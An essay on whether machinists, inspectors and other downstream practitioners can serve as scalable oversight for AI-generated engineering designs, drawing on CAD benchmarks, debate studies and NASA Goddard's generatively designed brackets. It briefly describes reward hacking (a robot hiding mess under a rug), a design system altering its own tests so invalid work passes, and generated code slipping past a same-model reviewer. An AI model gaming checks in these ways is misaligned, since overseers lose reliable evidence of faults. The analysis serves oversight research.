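# Using downstream practitioner review to oversee AI-generated engineering designs

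## AI-generated designs, the people who build and use them, and scalable oversight

An AI-generated design is a specification for a physical object, such as a bracket or a circuit board, whose geometry or layout came mainly from software. A person specifies what the object must do, how large it may be and what it must attach to, and the software proposes the shape or layout. Manufacturing engineers then check whether a factory can produce the object, machinists cut it, inspectors measure it, assemblers fit it, and owners and repairers deal with it for years afterwards. These people are all downstream practitioners, meaning that they work with a design after it is drawn. They have always caught some of the designer's mistakes.

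Software can now produce candidate designs in minutes, which strains the people who have to check them. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they look for ways to judge AI output that stay reliable when there is too much of it, or it is too difficult, for people to check unaided. Most of their work concerns text and code, where a person or another model reads an answer and decides whether to accept it. A physical part can also jam, bend or crack, which provides another kind of evidence about the design, but it is much less clear whether that evidence arrives early and cheaply enough to serve as oversight.

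### How software produces a design

In topology optimisation, an engineer specifies the space a part may occupy, where it bolts to its neighbours, and the loads it must bear. Starting from the whole space, the software runs a finite element analysis (FEA), a simulation that divides the part into small elements to predict stress, deflection and vibration. It thins out the elements that carry little load and repeats the analysis until mostly load-bearing material remains. Generative design is the usual commercial name for software that combines this search with manufacturing limits, such as requiring that a milling cutter can reach every surface. NASA engineers have designed spaceflight brackets this way, and the results tend to look like bone. The search accounts only for the loads that someone entered, so if technicians will use a bracket as a handhold and nobody entered that load, it has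 no effect on the shape.

Language models instead write a program that builds the CAD model, the computer model that defines a part's geometry. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) describes this "programmatic CAD" as a good match for language models, which can work in code instead of imitating a person clicking through menus. *FllumaOne* (2026) points out that engineers can read the script too. A typical request, from *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026), is for a plate 150 mm by 100 mm by 4 mm, with six M5 holes equally spaced on a centred circle 60 mm across. The same paper cautions that a script can run without error and still produce wrong dimensions or omit features.

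How often that happens depends heavily on the task. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 systems, each a model paired with agent software, on 100 jobs in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. Each attempt gets one score from 0 to 1 for how well the finished shape matches a reference and another for whether the named dimensions are correct. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a zero on either gives zero overall. Where a part has ten or more listed dimensions, each wrong or missing one takes 0.1 off the dimension score. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, averaged 61% overall and 85% at rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. No system averaged more than 45% on jobs that asked for a part and then an alteration to it. Across all systems, three in ten attempts scored zero. On one trussed plate with 86 listed dimensions, eight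 of the 13 systems scored zero because they got at least a dozen dimensions wrong or left them where the checker could not find them.

GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57%, a few points behind the leader, took only about 14 minutes and $3 in model fees per job. At that pace, a single agent running continuously would produce roughly a hundred CAD models a day. Chen and colleagues state that their scores do not certify a part as ready to manufacture. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured part of the gap between benchmark scores and readiness for manufacture, using eight older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models wrote 2,400 CAD programs, of which 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid. Of those valid solids, 58% broke at least one stated engineering or manufacturability requirement.

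To design a circuit board, an engineer draws a schematic, a diagram of which components connect to which. Layout then turns the schematic into a physical board by positioning the components (placement) and joining them with copper traces across several layers (routing). *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as an optimisation problem. The router minimises a weighted sum of trace length and the number of vias (plated holes that carry a trace from one layer to another) without breaking any design rule, such as the minimum gap between unrelated traces. Learned layout software practises by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for boards that come closer to this goal. *Component Centric Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to placement, with a reward for short wires and no overlaps. The policy that Song and colleagues trained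 on synthetic boards beat every router it was compared with on small real boards but fell behind the strongest rule-based router on larger ones. Their formula doesn't include whether a technician can get a probe onto a test point, so a board with a perfect score can still be frustrating to debug.

Quilter, a company in Los Angeles, sells a tool of this kind. According to VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer*, the company trained it on feedback from electromagnetic, thermal and manufacturing constraints and deliberately avoided training it on boards that people had drawn. Nijhawan (2026) describes the demonstration computer as going from schematic to fabrication-ready layout, so the tool laid out the board but did not devise the circuit.

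### One plate, from requirement to use

The plate with six holes might have to carry a small motor. The engineer who asks for it knows what the motor weighs, which bolts are in the storeroom and what the customer will pay, but puts little of this in the prompt. M5 is a metric thread 5 mm across, and an "M5 hole" can be either a clearance hole about 5.5 mm wide, which the bolt passes through, or a threaded hole, which a machinist drills at 4.2 mm and then taps. The engineer hasn't specified which, so the language model might draw plain 5 mm holes, which are too tight for the bolts to pass through freely and too wide to thread.

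The plate looks fine on screen. An analyst runs an FEA using its geometry, the properties of the aluminium and whatever loads and supports the engineer supplied. The analysis can show that the plate will sag under the motor, but it is unlikely to reveal the error in the holes, because half a millimetre on their diameter barely changes the stress. Simulation is better at catching other faults that the eye misses. In one case from Singh and colleagues, a generated program had wrongly tied a flange's bolt circle to the flange's radius. Every size of the part simulated without an error, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference design.

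The next step is manufacturability review, also called design-for-manufacturability (DFM) review, in which a person or software checks that a given process can make the design at acceptable cost. The manufacturing engineer has the CAD model, a drawing with tolerances (the permitted deviations from each stated dimension) and knowledge of the shop's machines. The reviewer should notice the 5 mm holes, since they suit neither way of using an M5 bolt. If the reviewer misses them, they become an escape, a fault that passes a check meant to catch it. The reviewer may well not know what the motor weighs, and so cannot say whether 4 mm is thick enough.

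The machinist works from the drawing but learns things while cutting the aluminium that aren't in any file. For instance, a thin plate can bow as the vice tightens, then spring out of flat when it comes off the machine. A machinist who notices a problem with the holes can call the engineer or drill them as drawn. The inspector then measures the finished plate against the same drawing, so if the drawing asks for 5.00 mm holes and they measure 5.00 mm, the plate passes whether or not that is the right size.

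An analyst, a manufacturing engineer, a machinist and an inspector all see the design before an assembler picks up a bolt and finds the fault in under a minute. Testing can reveal faults that assembly doesn't. A technician runs the motor on the plate for hours under the loads in a test plan, and may find that it vibrates badly at one speed. Most test plans are too short to reveal a crack that takes two years to grow. That crack appears as a field failure, which is a failure after the product has been delivered and put to use. The owner hears a rattle and the repairer sees the fracture, but neither has the drawing, the assumed loads or the original request.

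This fragmentation predates AI-generated design. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Alam, Lentsch and colleagues draw on interviews with engineers, manufacturers and executives to describe skilled engineers and operators who rely on compartmentalised information and have a limited view of the whole path from design to manufacture. A machinist who rang to ask why a hole was 5 mm wide used to reach the person who chose that width. If an AI generated the design, the person who answers may not have chosen it and may have to guess the reason. Whatever they decide, the next plate will change only if somebody revises the design through an engineering change, which is a recorded and approved alteration to a released design.

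### Scalable oversight, in principle and in 2026

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants an office that would please someone who had spent a few hours examining it. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the trainers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on these signals but badly on the real objective. The paper proposed treating careful evaluation as a limited resource. The robot might see its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, and learn from those which quick signals predict it and when. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) attributed the difficulty to aspects of an objective that are "too expensive to be frequently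 evaluated during training".

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) is about how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task needs. It recommends an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts mark the result only at the end. In the paper's own trial, which used answer keys in place of experts, people chatting with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experts in sandwiching are there to catch mistakes before they have consequences in the outside world, whereas downstream practitioners are often the people who face those consequences.

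Later results are mixed. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled chains of AI systems in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one. When the stronger model was rated 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style scale, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, designed so that about half the judges started from a false belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy changed little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain from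 debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. Debate did help the human judges, but 57.6% accuracy on a choice between two answers is a poor basis for approving a load-bearing part.

The single adviser is also the more familiar arrangement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in that position, and cites earlier experiments in which many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Honesty does not fully solve this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can sway a judge.

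For engineering, the quantity of AI output may be the more pressing problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds expert understanding. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of work. Software companies have faced the problem first. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change in OpenAI's internal repositories, and that developers have begun to rely on its approval as verification. Trębacz also described several times dismissing the reviewer's comments as wrong, then finding after an hour of digging that they were right.

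### Reading a design and bolting it down

When judges assess a model's writing during training, the model can learn what they like, but a bolt jams in a tight hole however persuasive the design notes are. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, want future AI agents to learn much more from physical results like this. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also allow for human opinion if it rests on consequences, such as how a cake tastes. Judging the recipe only predicts the taste, and most design review similarly predicts how a design will perform.

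Physical evidence has its own weaknesses. It uses up material and machine time, and some tests destroy the part. It covers only the conditions that actually occurred, so a ten-hour bench test doesn't show that a plate will last longer or survive different conditions. A person still has to notice the result, trace it to the right cause and tell someone. The mathematical guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. These two error rates fit a workshop well, since a worn gauge raises the first and a hurried inspector raises the second.

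Much of what downstream practitioners do falls between reading a design and physically testing it. A manufacturing engineer who looks at a CAD model on a screen is giving an opinion, much as a debate judge does, although one informed by years of seeing which parts came off the machine correctly. A machinist also starts with an opinion about the drawing, but then tests it by making the part. It therefore seems a mistake to give everything these practitioners say the authority of a physical test.

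### Fewer errors, less checking

Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, argue that automated design systems will presumably make many errors at first and fewer later, and that people will probably check less as errors become rarer. Any single error then has a better chance of getting through. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it deserves, adds to the effect. Language models encourage this bias because they can state false things convincingly.

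Better design software may not reduce the share of designs that go out faulty if reviewers become less careful. If a share e of designs have a fault and reviewers catch a share c of those, then e(1 − c) of all designs go out faulty. When 10% of designs have faults and reviewers catch 90% of them, 1% go out faulty. If better software cuts e to 2% but reviewers relax and catch only half, the figure is still 1%, because e has fallen fivefold while the share missed, 1 − c, has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%. If the software also produces ten times as many designs, ten times as many faulty ones go out. The number of faulty designs that go out falls only if e falls by a larger factor than the rise in 1 − c multiplied by the growth in volume.

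No one seems to have measured that race for mechanical parts. Göpfert and colleagues call their considerations theoretical and ask for empirical work to test them. The nearest evidence comes from software, where Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. This fits the prediction, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers were overworked rather than too trusting. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

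Göpfert and colleagues propose, among other principles, that humans should control the overall design process and be accountable for it. Humans should also define each task narrowly and confine the design system to a sandbox with restricted permissions. The system should ask for clarification when in doubt (a question about clearance or thread would have saved the plate), and engineers should judge the result in its wider setting. In their example, a system given a purely technical brief for a rain jacket might coat it in toxic "forever chemicals" because these repel water so well.

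Two further principles concern verification. Explainable design requires the people responsible for a design to understand it well enough to assess its safety, even if they do not understand how the software produced it. Tested design also requires thorough physical or simulated trials, because human understanding is fallible and rarely complete. Göpfert and colleagues insist on both, and expect testing to matter more if AI-driven development erodes engineers' understanding over time. Topology optimisation already makes the first principle harder to meet. An engineer can explain why a conventional bracket has a rib in a certain place, but may be able to say only that an optimised strut follows the path of the stress. Bodkin and colleagues want comprehension audits for AI research, in which the people responsible explain their work to an independent auditor without AI help and stop development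 if they cannot. A similar audit for engineering designs would be one way to find out how much engineers still understand.

Göpfert and colleagues also hold that a design system must not check its own designs or alter its own requirements, since changing the test can make an invalid solution count as valid. OpenAI's code review does not meet that standard. According to Trębacz, the reviewer and the code generator are parts of the same model, and generated code slipping past the reviewer is a known risk. An outside machine shop is separate from the design software almost by default, but a shop that is paid by the part has some reason to make what the drawing shows without mentioning any problems it sees.

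### Four questions for any downstream verdict

The value of a downstream verdict as oversight depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to a machinist's phone call as much as to a warranty claim.

1. Which faults can the reviewer see? The assembler could see that the bolts jammed and had no means of seeing a crack that would take two years to grow. Much depends on what information travels with the part.
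2. What does a verdict cost? The price may be a few minutes of an engineer's attention, a scrapped blank, a ruined prototype or an injury. At a hundred designs a day, even the few minutes add up to more than one person's working day.
3. How soon does it come? A comment on a CAD model costs one edit. The same comment after a production run means scrap, and after delivery it may mean a recall.
4. Does it change later designs? A machinist who quietly opens the holes to 5.5 mm delivers a good plate and leaves the prompt, the script and the CAD model as they were. The next order arrives with the same 5 mm holes, perhaps at a shop where nobody notices.

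## NASA's generatively designed brackets and the machine shops that made them

Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, began experimenting with generative design during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 100 hours of seed funding. His experiments led to Evolved Structures, a process that now produces brackets and mounts for scientific instruments. The case is useful for judging downstream review because McClelland published human and AI designs for the same bracket, had commercial shops make the AI versions, tested some of them to failure, and later wrote a guide that gives designers rules based on workshop experience.

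Lessons from the machine shop are also hard to reuse on spacecraft instruments. In NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), McClelland points out that every instrument Goddard builds is unique. A car maker that finds a fault in a bracket can correct the next thousand, but Goddard may never make that bracket again. A lesson helps later only if it applies to parts with quite different shapes.

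### From requirements to a finished part

The engineer starts by writing down every known requirement and where it came from. *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* (McClelland, 2024) lists bolt patterns, glued surfaces, clearances, loads, thermal needs and the lowest acceptable vibration frequency. The engineer then models two kinds of shapes. Preserves are pieces of the part that must exist, such as the pad of metal around each bolt hole. Obstacles are volumes that must stay empty, such as the path of a light beam or the space above a bolt head. Everywhere else, the software can add metal or leave it out.

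To define the loads, the engineer treats each mounted component as a point mass at its centre of gravity and applies an acceleration to it. Ideally the project's stress analysts supply the acceleration, but early in a project the engineer can read it from a standard curve, which assigns higher accelerations to lighter hardware. In one example, a part carries components of 5 kg and 10 kg. The engineer adds 20% for the part's own mass, for a total of 18 kg, and the curve gives an acceleration of about 32 times gravity. The engineer applies this along each of three axes separately. The engineer also sets a mass target (a fifth of the mass carried is a reasonable first guess) and usually asks for the stiffest part with that mass. Manufacturing settings describe the machine. For milling, the default is a cutter at least 0.125 inches (3.2 mm) wide, and the engineer chooses the directions from which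 it can approach.

Goddard mostly runs the optimisation in Autodesk's Fusion 360. The software fills the available space with small cubes called voxels. Topology optimisation then removes cubes, but only those that the chosen machine could cut away. Finally, the software smooths the stepped surface and offers several designs. The engineer picks one, deletes stray surfaces and straightens lumpy struts so that a shop can cut them more easily.

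The cubes are too coarse to show narrow peaks of stress near the bolts, so the engineer runs a more detailed FEA before anyone makes the part. The calculated stresses must leave a safety factor of 1.25 against permanent bending and 1.4 against breaking. A shop then mills or prints the part directly from the CAD model. An inspector measures the bolt pads and spot-checks the size and position of each strut, mainly to catch gross errors such as the shop using the wrong CAD file. Finally, the part goes through vibration and load tests.

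### The EXCITE bracket

One of the first applications was a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope that hangs from a high-altitude balloon to study giant planets orbiting close to their stars. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg mirror assembly to the back of the telescope, behind the main mirror, where a small steerable mirror directs light towards a guide camera and the science detector. The bracket had to fit four bolts on one side and three on the other, stay out of the light path, and survive the jolt of the parachute opening, which the team put at 10 times gravity vertically and 3 times sideways. Its target mass was 0.2 kg. Its first mode, the lowest frequency at which it naturally vibrates, had to be above 100 Hz so that the telescope's cooling machinery would not make it shake.

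In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2022), McClelland describes how a design engineer and a stress analyst spent two days designing the bracket themselves. They began with two flat plates joined by ribs, which were almost three times too heavy. Cutting pockets into the plates solved the weight problem but left the bracket far too flexible, and adjusting the pockets recovered only some of the stiffness. They then tried a radically different layout that met both targets, but neither a milling machine nor a metal printer could readily make it. For the AI versions, one engineer spent about 30 minutes entering the requirements, and the software ran for about an hour. McClelland's 2023 slides of the same title give the figures for each version.

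| Version | Mass (kg) | First mode (Hz) | First mode per kg (Hz/kg) | Peak stress (MPa) | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1, ribbed plates | 0.59 | 137 | 232 | 26.3 | Can be milled |
| Human 2, pockets added | 0.18 | 37 | 205 | 189 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| Human 3, pockets adjusted | 0.27 | 65 | 240 | 103 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| Human 4, new layout | 0.18 | 108 | 600 | 60.7 | Cannot be milled or printed, no quote |
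| AI, for milling | 0.20 | 147 | 740 | 14.8 | $1,000, 3 days |
| AI, for printing | 0.20 | 177 | 885 | 11.2 | $2,000, 3 weeks |

McClelland's headline claim that the AI designs performed more than three times better compares their figures of 740 and 885 with the third human version's 240. That version was overweight and missed the vibration requirement by a wide margin. The AI designs improved on the fourth version's 600 by 23% and 48%, and the fourth version failed only because nobody could readily make it. The software's main advantage on this bracket may therefore have been that it searched only among shapes a machine could produce. The human team found out whether each shape could be made after drawing it, when online quoting services either priced the uploaded model or did not.

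The time saving is large however it is counted. If both engineers worked two eight-hour days, the human versions took 32 hours of labour, compared with half an hour for the generated design, which still needed detailed validation. According to the 2024 guide, an experienced user can design and validate a simple part with known requirements in as little as a day, which is a fairer figure to compare with the engineers' two days. The comparison covers only one bracket, and according to the slides McClelland was the stress analyst on the human team. He reports similar gains on 20 other applications but does not publish human versions of those parts in the same detail.

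In a later paper on the telescope, *The EXoplanet Climate Infrared TElescope (EXCITE)*, Rehm, Altermatt and colleagues (2026) report that its two coolers run at 45 Hz and 49 Hz, and that their electronics suppress vibration at up to three times those frequencies. Three times 49 is 147, exactly the predicted first mode of the milled AI bracket. This seems to have done no harm, since the team measured no effect from the coolers on the telescope's pointing. The coolers' frequencies may also have changed after McClelland designed the bracket. But "above 100 Hz" was an incomplete requirement for a bracket that will not resonate with the coolers, because it gave the software no reason to avoid 147 Hz.

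### Shaking and breaking the brackets

Three companies made brackets for the vibration tests. Protolabs milled one on a three-axis machine, Zero Hour Parts milled another on a five-axis machine, which can approach the metal from almost any angle, and 3D Systems printed a third. All three brackets had a first-mode frequency within 3% of the FEA prediction. This frequency depends on a part's overall mass and stiffness, so small local errors in the model hardly affect it. An engineer who relied on simulation alone would have been right about this property, but the test also confirmed that the shops had made what the CAD model described.

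Strength was much harder to predict. Engineers loaded some of the brackets until they failed, and the failure loads were generally more than three times the predicted loads. McClelland thinks this is because the prediction used the highest stress at any single point in the FEA model. In these parts, the highest stress is usually confined to a small area near a bolt, and the rest of the metal has plenty of strength to spare. The error was on the safe side, but an engineer who wants to remove more metal cannot tell from such a prediction how much is safe to remove.

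The guide now tells engineers to discount some of these peaks. The simulation treats a bolted surface as perfectly rigid, which produces unrealistic stress at its edge, so McClelland recommends using the value one element away. In the guide's example, this lowers the stress from 232.5 MPa to 83 MPa. To pass, a part needs a positive margin of safety, which is usually the material's strength divided by the product of the safety factor and the stress, minus one. For aluminium that yields at about 240 MPa, with a safety factor of 1.25, the margin is −0.17 at the original peak and +1.3 at the corrected stress, so the part passes only with the correction. The load tests support this convention, but an analyst who applied it to a real stress peak could approve a part that later cracks.

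The FEA predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, but the milled one proved significantly stronger. This is the most worrying result for anyone relying on simulation, because an engineer choosing the strongest bracket from the computer results would have picked the wrong one, and measuring the finished parts would not have revealed the mistake. McClelland suggests that the material data may explain the error. Engineers have accurate strength figures for the aluminium plate that the shops milled, but the figures for the printed alloys came from manufacturers' data sheets, and the strength of printed metal can vary with the machine and the settings. McClelland tested very few parts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All of them were strong enough that the wrong choice would probably still have been safe.

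None of these tests could reveal a load that nobody had thought of. In the slides, McClelland lists "garbage in / garbage out" among the pitfalls and adds that human designs have the same problem and are no more robust against unplanned loads. The guide mentions an astronaut's kick as a load that an engineer might need to enter.

The milled bracket cost $1,000 and arrived in three days, a modest price for physical evidence about a NASA telescope part. McClelland hopes to use this speed to run "hardware-rich", building and testing early instead of designing for years first, because in his experience most problems appear when somebody tries to make the part. A single AI agent could produce a hundred CAD models a day, and the brackets alone would then cost $100,000 daily, so this approach suits the few designs that pass cheaper checks.

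### Workshop experience as design rules

A machinist's advice about one part can become a rule that takes almost no effort to apply to the next one. The clearest of several such rules in the guide concerns the space around a bolt, where the engineer has to define an obstacle so that the software does not grow metal over the washer. McClelland makes the obstacle 0.14 inches (about 3.6 mm) wider than the washer. Of this, 0.125 inches is the diameter of a typical milling cutter, which leaves rounded inside corners that could stop the washer from sitting flat. The other 0.014 inches allows for error in the position of the hole. A modern milling machine can be off by 0.005 inches in each of two directions, so the hole's centre can be about 0.007 inches from where it should be, and the obstacle needs that much extra room on every side. For a quarter-inch bolt with a 0.468-inch washer, the obstacle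 is 0.608 inches wide.

Another rule is that engineers should model a hole that needs a thread at the diameter of the drill, so that a shop working exactly to the CAD model can still cut the thread. For a quarter-inch bolt, a threaded hole is 0.201 inches wide in the model and a clearance hole is 0.281. This rule would have prevented the trouble with the motor plate's ambiguous 5 mm holes.

The guide also describes a part with four bolts close together, where the software had given each bolt its own small pad at the end of a strut. Separate pads gave the better ratio of stiffness to mass, but they deflected during machining. A normal design study uses loads from launch and use, so its FEA would not include the force of a cutter on a half-finished part. McClelland now suggests joining the pads when bolts are roughly three to ten bolt diameters apart. Joined pads add weight, but they can be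 easier to make and provide a second load path if one fails.

A machinist who quietly fixes a part never provides this kind of feedback. The fault appeared only once somebody was cutting metal, so the first feedback came late, after machine time had been used. But the lesson applies to any part with closely spaced bolts, and the next designer can use it before the shop sees a drawing. The rule is advice rather than a ban, which seems sensible because saving a gram may sometimes justify more difficult machining.

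The guide's rules also take into account the work of assemblers and inspectors, who may have helped shape them. A bolt needs empty space above it at least twice its length, and the wrench should not have to tilt more than 15 degrees. For crowded assemblies, McClelland recommends rehearsing the build with a cheap plastic print or in virtual reality. He advises adding spare threaded holes because technicians often discover during assembly that they need somewhere to attach a cable or a thermal blanket. Before finishing the drawing, designers should also consult the person who will inspect the part, since a bone-shaped part has few flat surfaces to measure from.

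Rules are limited as a form of oversight because they cover only problems that somebody has already had. They also depend on assumptions about the shop. The washer rule is based on a particular cutter, and the guide gives a smaller allowance for small bolts, where the shop is likely to use a thinner cutter. McClelland calls his recommendations "smart defaults" that a project's own requirements override.

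### The person responsible for the build

In the guide, McClelland tells engineers to supplement written rules by contacting the likely manufacturer early and getting feedback before the design is final. He accepts automated feedback for simpler parts but says that printed parts and parts for five-axis milling need a human reviewer. The feedback should come from the person who prepares the part for fabrication and "is responsible for the successful build".

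McClelland says the aim is to avoid delays and cost, but doesn't explain why it should be that person. Their work suggests a reason. For a milled part, they use computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software to turn the CAD model into cutter movements. They work out how to clamp an object with hardly any flat sides, which cutter will fit between the struts, and what will bend once most of the surrounding metal is gone. For a printed part, they decide which way up to build it and where it needs temporary supports. A salesperson at the same company may know little about the job beyond the machine's maximum part size.

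The programmer who approves a part also has a reason to check it carefully, because if it moves under the cutter, they have to explain the scrap and start again. This fits the experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable verified more. Accountability for the build can also bias the programmer's advice, because thicker struts make their job easier while someone else has to deal with the extra weight. The programmer may also know nothing about the loads, so their approval is good evidence that the shop can make the part but weak evidence that the part will do its job.

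### The case for removing handovers

In Goddard's usual process, a designer models the part, a stress analyst in a different organisation checks it, someone makes a drawing, and a machinist evaluates the drawing before cutting metal. On NASA's podcast, McClelland compares these handovers to a game of telephone. An analyst can miss a subtlety in the model, or a designer may not know about something that happens in manufacturing. The process is also slow, producing perhaps one revision every week or two if things are going well, while the software produces about one a minute. In the 2022 paper, he claims that the new process leads to fewer mistakes because it removes the handovers. The 2023 slides show both processes as flowcharts, and the new one has no box marked "Machinist evaluates drawing". According to the slides, Protolabs, which made one of the test brackets, has more than 500 milling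 machines and no traditional machinists.

The argument works well for handovers that only copy information. An analyst who rebuilds a designer's model or retypes the same loads can introduce errors, and nobody learns anything from the work. But a machinist who evaluates a drawing may know things the designer doesn't. Skipping that evaluation means nothing can get lost between designer and machinist, but it also means nobody warns that the pads will bend. McClelland publishes no count of mistakes under the old process or the new one, so the claim rests on his experience and the reasoning.

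His experience does support a fair criticism of the old process. He says on the podcast that machinists always look at the design, but sometimes they give no feedback and "just grumble about how hard it is to make" before making it anyway. Such a review takes time and doesn't change the next design. Removing it therefore loses less than the flowchart suggests, at least in shops where machinists usually just grumbled.

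Using a single tool also creates a problem that the telephone comparison doesn't cover. When the engineer moves from optimisation to detailed FEA in Fusion 360, the software transfers the loads, supports and materials automatically. That prevents copying errors, but if the engineer entered 3 times gravity where the real figure was 10, the validation will also use 3 and the part may pass. An analyst who worked out the loads independently could notice the discrepancy. Göpfert and colleagues had this sort of risk in mind when they argued that a design system must not check its own work. At Goddard, FEA specialists do analyse flight parts further. The guide suggests speeding this up by exporting the analysis file from Fusion 360, but that file could contain the same wrong loads.

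On Goddard's web page *Generative Design*, McClelland says that the algorithms "do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. His slides list a skills gap as a barrier to adoption, since the engineer running the process needs to know something about design, analysis and manufacturing. Previously, three or four people shared this knowledge and handed the work from one to the next.

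The guide's advice is better than the flowchart. It leaves the copying and the first rounds of analysis to software, and has the person preparing the build comment before the design is final, when a change requires only an edit. In the old process, the machinist commented after somebody had finished the drawing. The evidence from Goddard suggests that having this conversation late was a bigger problem than having it at all.

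### From a guide to code

The process has spread since the early brackets. In *Text-to-spaceship*, an interview with McClelland, Holmes reports more than 60 applications and a turnaround of under 48 hours from requirements to machined metal. McClelland told Holmes that the guide developed because each new application exposes complications nobody had considered. *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, published by create, describes an optical bench, the base that holds an instrument's optical parts in position, whose mass fell from 3.6 kg to about 600 g. A shop milled the new version from a single block of aluminium, replacing around ten parts with one.

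Goddard is now turning the guide into code using Synera, a program that links engineering tools. An engineer describes the part in text or speech, an AI agent writes a standard input file, and the system returns a CAD model, an FEA model and a stress report. Aviation Week's *Time to First Article*, an advertisement for a 2026 webinar, claims that agents at NASA and Airbus can cut design time from weeks to hours while still meeting every engineering requirement. The advertisement is poor evidence for either claim, but it shows how the industry is marketing these agents.

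Coding the rules helps with oversight at high volume because the software can apply the washer clearance to every bolt on every part, even when the engineer has never heard of it. But fewer people will see the assumptions behind the rules. An engineer who reads the guide can see that the clearance depends on a 0.125-inch cutter and ask whether the shop plans to use one, while an engineer who describes a bracket to a chatbot may not know to ask. The guide's advice to consult the person responsible for the build is much harder to automate than a clearance, so it is probably the part most at risk of being lost.

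*New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) describes a system from MIT researchers that shows the designer regions of a structure for feedback while the algorithm is still generating it. The designer could then catch a thin strut that no written rule covers. Because the feedback comes from the designer, a machinist's knowledge informs the design only if the designer already has it or consults a machinist.

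### What has flown

EXCITE made a test flight from New Mexico on 31 August 2024 that lasted just over ten hours, about five of them at around 40 km altitude. It carried a structure called the transfer box, whose design Rehm and colleagues credit to McClelland's 2022 paper. The transfer box connects the telescope to the cryostat, the insulated vessel that keeps the science detector cold, and supports the steerable mirror and the guide camera. It is probably the part that McClelland called the cryostat mount, which was the only early application where printing proved critically better than milling, because milling such a large part from solid titanium would have cost too much. Rehm and colleagues do not say whether the small bracket from the comparison also flew.

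The team recovered the telescope without significant damage, so the transfer box evidently survived the launch, the parachute and the landing. The flight gave less evidence of how steadily the box held the optics. A GPS compass lost contact immediately after launch, and without it the telescope could not follow stars long enough to switch on its fine guidance system. The mirror mechanism worked when the team operated it, but nobody measured its precision on a star in flight.

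The flight also revealed a fault in the motors that tilt the telescope up and down. They should have moved through 35 degrees but moved through only about 12. The team believes that the aluminium housings shrank more than the steel bearings inside them as the air cooled, and squeezed the bearings out of shape. Engineers had tested the motors in a cold vacuum chamber before the flight without finding the fault. Afterwards they remade the housings in steel and repeated the chamber test at temperatures down to −60 °C, this time with 225 kg of metal in place of the instrument. There is no indication that generative design was involved in the housings. But McClelland said in 2022 that his tools did not simulate heat, so they could not have predicted this kind of fault either.

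The first science flight will test the structure for at least 25 times as long as the flight over New Mexico did. Brown University's *Brown physics faculty, students head to Antarctica* (2026) gives a launch window opening in December 2026 and a planned flight of 11 to 14 days. The team had to take the telescope apart to fit it into a shipping container, so they must reassemble and realign it at McMurdo Station before launch.

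## An OpenAI device and a Quilter computer: review before the first build

Each of Goddard's test brackets was a single piece of metal, so a reviewer mainly had to judge whether a machine could make that shape. An electronic device is harder to review because its circuit board has to work electrically, fit inside an enclosure and be put together on an assembly line, and different people usually check each requirement. AI did much of the design work for two such devices. In December 2025 Quilter announced Project Speedrun, a Linux computer with two boards laid out by Quilter's software, and in November 2026 OpenAI described a small gadget that GPT-6 Astra had designed from the outside in.

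### The OpenAI device

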